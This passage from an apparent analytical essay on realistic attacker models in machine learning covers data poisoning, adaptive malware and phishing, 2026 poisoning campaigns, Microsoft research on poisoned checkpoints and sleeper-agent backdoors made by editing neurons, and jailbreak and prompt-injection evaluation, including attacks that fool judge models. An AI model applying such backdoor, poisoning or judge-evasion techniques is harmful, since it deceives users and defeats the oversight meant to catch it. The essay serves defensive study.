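With 50 devices in a round, one compromised device can then contribute at most τ/50 to the average. At the realistic shares of compromised devices, attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point.

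The attacker in these tests knows the server's rule and the value of τ, and fits the updates to them. The study therefore supports giving attackers a smaller budget, but not testing with attackers who are unaware of the defence. It also leaves out backdoors and other targeted attacks, which can need far fewer poisoned examples. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) reports an attack that gets past every defence it tested, but the attacker controls 10% of the devices, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning.

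### Attackers who respond to defences

Spammers and malware authors have often adapted without using gradients. Spammers disguised incriminating words and put their text into images designed to evade detection. Malware authors wrote viruses that encrypt their contents and randomise the code that decrypts them, which makes copies harder to recognise.

Phishing has developed similarly. Some detectors compare a picture of a page with pictures of genuine login pages. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) found that attackers evade them by attacking the model's processing steps, imitating harmless logos or removing logos. According to Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, phishing kits now generate many variations of layout, colours and logos to defeat such comparisons.

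A June 2026 attack on software developers shows how quickly criminals can change their methods. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes the Miasma worm, which spread through packages of shared code. On June 1 it ran its malicious code through an installation script that security tools commonly inspect. By June 3 the attackers had moved the code to a part of the installation that most of those tools did not check. The new version affected 57 packages. On June 5 the worm reached Microsoft. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories. The attackers had planted files that steal credentials when a developer opens the project in certain programs, including AI coding agents.

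Miasma is only indirect evidence about attacks on machine learning, because it evaded ordinary security software rather than a trained model. But it shows that some criminals study defences and find their gaps within days. Human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it, gives more direct evidence about models. In the contest against prompt-injection defences, more than 500 people took part and succeeded by trial and error. They were competing for prizes, though, and criminals may not make the same effort.

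### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

In January 2026, activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that openly aims to damage AI models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it offers website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. An anonymous source says the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and notes that companies may be able to filter the code out.

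Unlike a backdoor, faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the correct code in the training data, so a few hundred documents would probably not be enough.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the Reddit group r/poison, founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members' coordinated false stories led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state for a time that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error appears to have been corrected since. The incident does not show that the posts had corrupted a model's training, because a search summary can repeat a web page it has just retrieved. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire. The company says it will keep changing its defences against fake content as the people behind it change their tactics.

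Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 describe more targeted attacks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Microsoft classes the report as research, and its summary describes what such files can do, which is a reason to check them but not evidence that criminals have used them. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no poisoned data, because the attacker edits fewer than ten neurons of a finished model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, confirms that this was a demonstration. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect the edits.

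A real attack from the same month is easy to confuse with these, but the attackers poisoned software, not a model or its training data. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents stole access credentials.

| Case | Status | Known effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Real campaign | None reported |
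| r/poison | Real campaign, with a false search summary | None shown |
| Poisoned datasets and checkpoints | Microsoft research | No criminal use established |
| Backdoor through edited neurons | Microsoft demonstration | Backdoor in a test model |
| Malicious agent software | Real attack | None; it stole credentials |

### Reasons to assume a stronger attacker

Defenders of the usual assumption reply that it doesn't have to describe the typical attacker, because a guarantee against the strongest attacker also limits the loss from all weaker ones. A proof does limit that loss, but only if the weaker attackers stay within the changes it allows. The random lines on handwritten digits went beyond those changes, although the attacker knew nothing about the network.

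Protection can also cost more than it saves if attacks are rare. Suppose that a share p of inputs comes from attackers who use the assumed attack. If a robust model is a percentage points less accurate on ordinary inputs and b points more accurate under attack, it makes fewer mistakes overall when

p · b > (1 − p) · a, or p > a/(a + b).

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results, the adversarially trained network from 2018 is 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended network on ordinary images and 44.0 points more accurate under attack, so it is worth using if attackers supply more than about 15% of the images. The top-ranked network loses 1.1 points and gains 73.7, which lowers the threshold to about 1.5%. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the top-ranked network's threshold falls to about 0.15%.

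This comparison is rough, because the networks differ in more than their training and real attackers may exceed the budget. But it shows that the case for planning against strong attackers depends partly on how good the defences are. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, recommends weighing ordinary accuracy against robustness in this way. He disagrees with his co-authors' view that a model with more ordinary errors should be assumed less secure. He argues that how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors matters more.

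Another reply is that attacks become easier once someone publishes them. The Miasma attacks followed the public release of a toolkit in May 2026, and NSFOCUS reports that the worm then spread rapidly and kept changing. Yet researchers had published gradient attacks on neural networks by 2013, and Apruzzese and colleagues still found no real case nine years later. To explain this, they quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the hard part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious identifying marks, not optimising the adversarial example. Publishing an algorithm does little to reduce that effort, though coding agents may now do so.

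A single capable attacker can also supply tools to many others. People who buy phishing kits, for example, do not need to understand the detectors. If a kit costs $100,000 to develop and 1,000 people buy it, each has to cover only $100. But an attack becomes easier to stop when many people copy it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed method produces a recognisable distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and use for training. The kit then loses its value unless it varies its output enough or its developers keep updating it.

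Some attacks cannot be shared easily. Even with good instructions, an attacker who wants to poison a federated model needs access to the phones that train it. By contrast, when one person poisons a public dataset, the changes reach every developer who trains on it.

### Attackers with limited queries, knowledge or money

More realistic attackers fall between one who knows everything and one who never adapts. An analyst can model them by limiting how many times the attacker may query the system, what the attacker knows, or what resources the attack may use.

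Some systems limit how many queries an attacker can make. A social media site might ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which leaves little room for trial and error. Carlini (2021) lists malware detection as a case where attackers have almost no query access and do not know the model or its features. A query limit helps only if the operator can enforce it across accounts and the attacker cannot practise on a similar model. Even a low limit may not protect a system whose inputs the attacker can change freely, since the random lines needed a median of six queries.

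Attackers often know one part of a system well and little about the rest. Gmail uses Magika, a model that Google has released publicly, to identify each file's type and send it to a suitable malware detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that researchers could design malware that Magika misidentifies, so that Gmail sends it to the wrong detector. The paper also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of using the gradient. An analyst therefore has to specify what the attacker knows about each part. Labels such as "white-box" are too vague, because papers disagree on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data.

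*Limited spending.* An attacker who wants money will attack only if

q · V > C,

where q is the chance of success, V is the value of a success and C is the total cost, including labour. If a success is worth $1,000 and the chance is 5%, the attack pays as long as it costs less than $50. A defence that lowers the chance to 1% deters everyone whose costs are above $10, although it still fails one time in a hundred. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, in *SpacePhish*, similarly criticise research that ignores what attacks and defences cost.

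The same percentage can be realistic in one system and not in another because attack costs differ. To reach a share of 0.01%, an attacker would pay millions of dollars for phones but only tens of dollars a year for expired domains.

A reasonable rule is to start with an attacker who knows the design, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, and to take away an advantage only if the defender can say what prevents the attacker from having it:

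| Limit on the attacker | Appropriate when | Inappropriate when |
|---|---|---|
| Few queries | The operator can count and block attempts across accounts | Attackers can practise on the model or a close copy |
| Partial knowledge | Attackers would have to break in to learn the rest, and the operator can replace any secret that leaks | Outsiders can infer the missing information from public material or the system's answers |
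| Limited spending | Attackers want money, and the operator can notice and repair the damage | Attackers have other motives, or one success does lasting harm |

The activists behind Poison Fountain illustrate the last exception. They want to damage AI models, so calculating their profit would not predict what they do. An analyst who claims that a defence works in general, for unknown users and systems, has no basis for assuming any of these limits.

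### Language models and the missing budget

The attacker's limits and the criteria for success are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. A jailbreak can use any text, and it succeeds if the answer is harmful, but nobody can define "harmful" precisely. Some successes are trivial, such as when a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

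Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that the judge can make mistakes, and that the attack itself can also work on it. A defence could even use the same judge to block answers, and would then get a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses. Results on commercial models are also hard to reproduce, because developers change the models after learning of new attacks, often without announcing it.

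This complicates the objection of Gilmer and colleagues. Small changes to images match few real attacks, but they are much easier to measure than the unrestricted text that real attackers use. Rando and colleagues mention the view that the field has become harder because it now deals with real security problems. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to improve scientific understanding. A loosely defined attack can be valuable for exposing a vulnerability if the harm is clear, but for scientific understanding they prefer narrow, exactly defined problems.

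Part of their argument is now out of date. In 2025 they wrote that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, but a year later OpenAI's GPT-Red found more successful prompt injections than human contestants did. Prompt injection is also easier to score than a jailbreak, because it has a clear test of success, such as whether an agent sent an unauthorised email.

Their warning about progress has held up better. Newer models resist most attacks, but Rando and colleagues distinguish this from worst-case security. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, looked secure only when the attacker was a weaker model. Testers cannot list every sentence an attacker might write, but they can report how the success rate changes with the attacker's ability, number of queries and spending.
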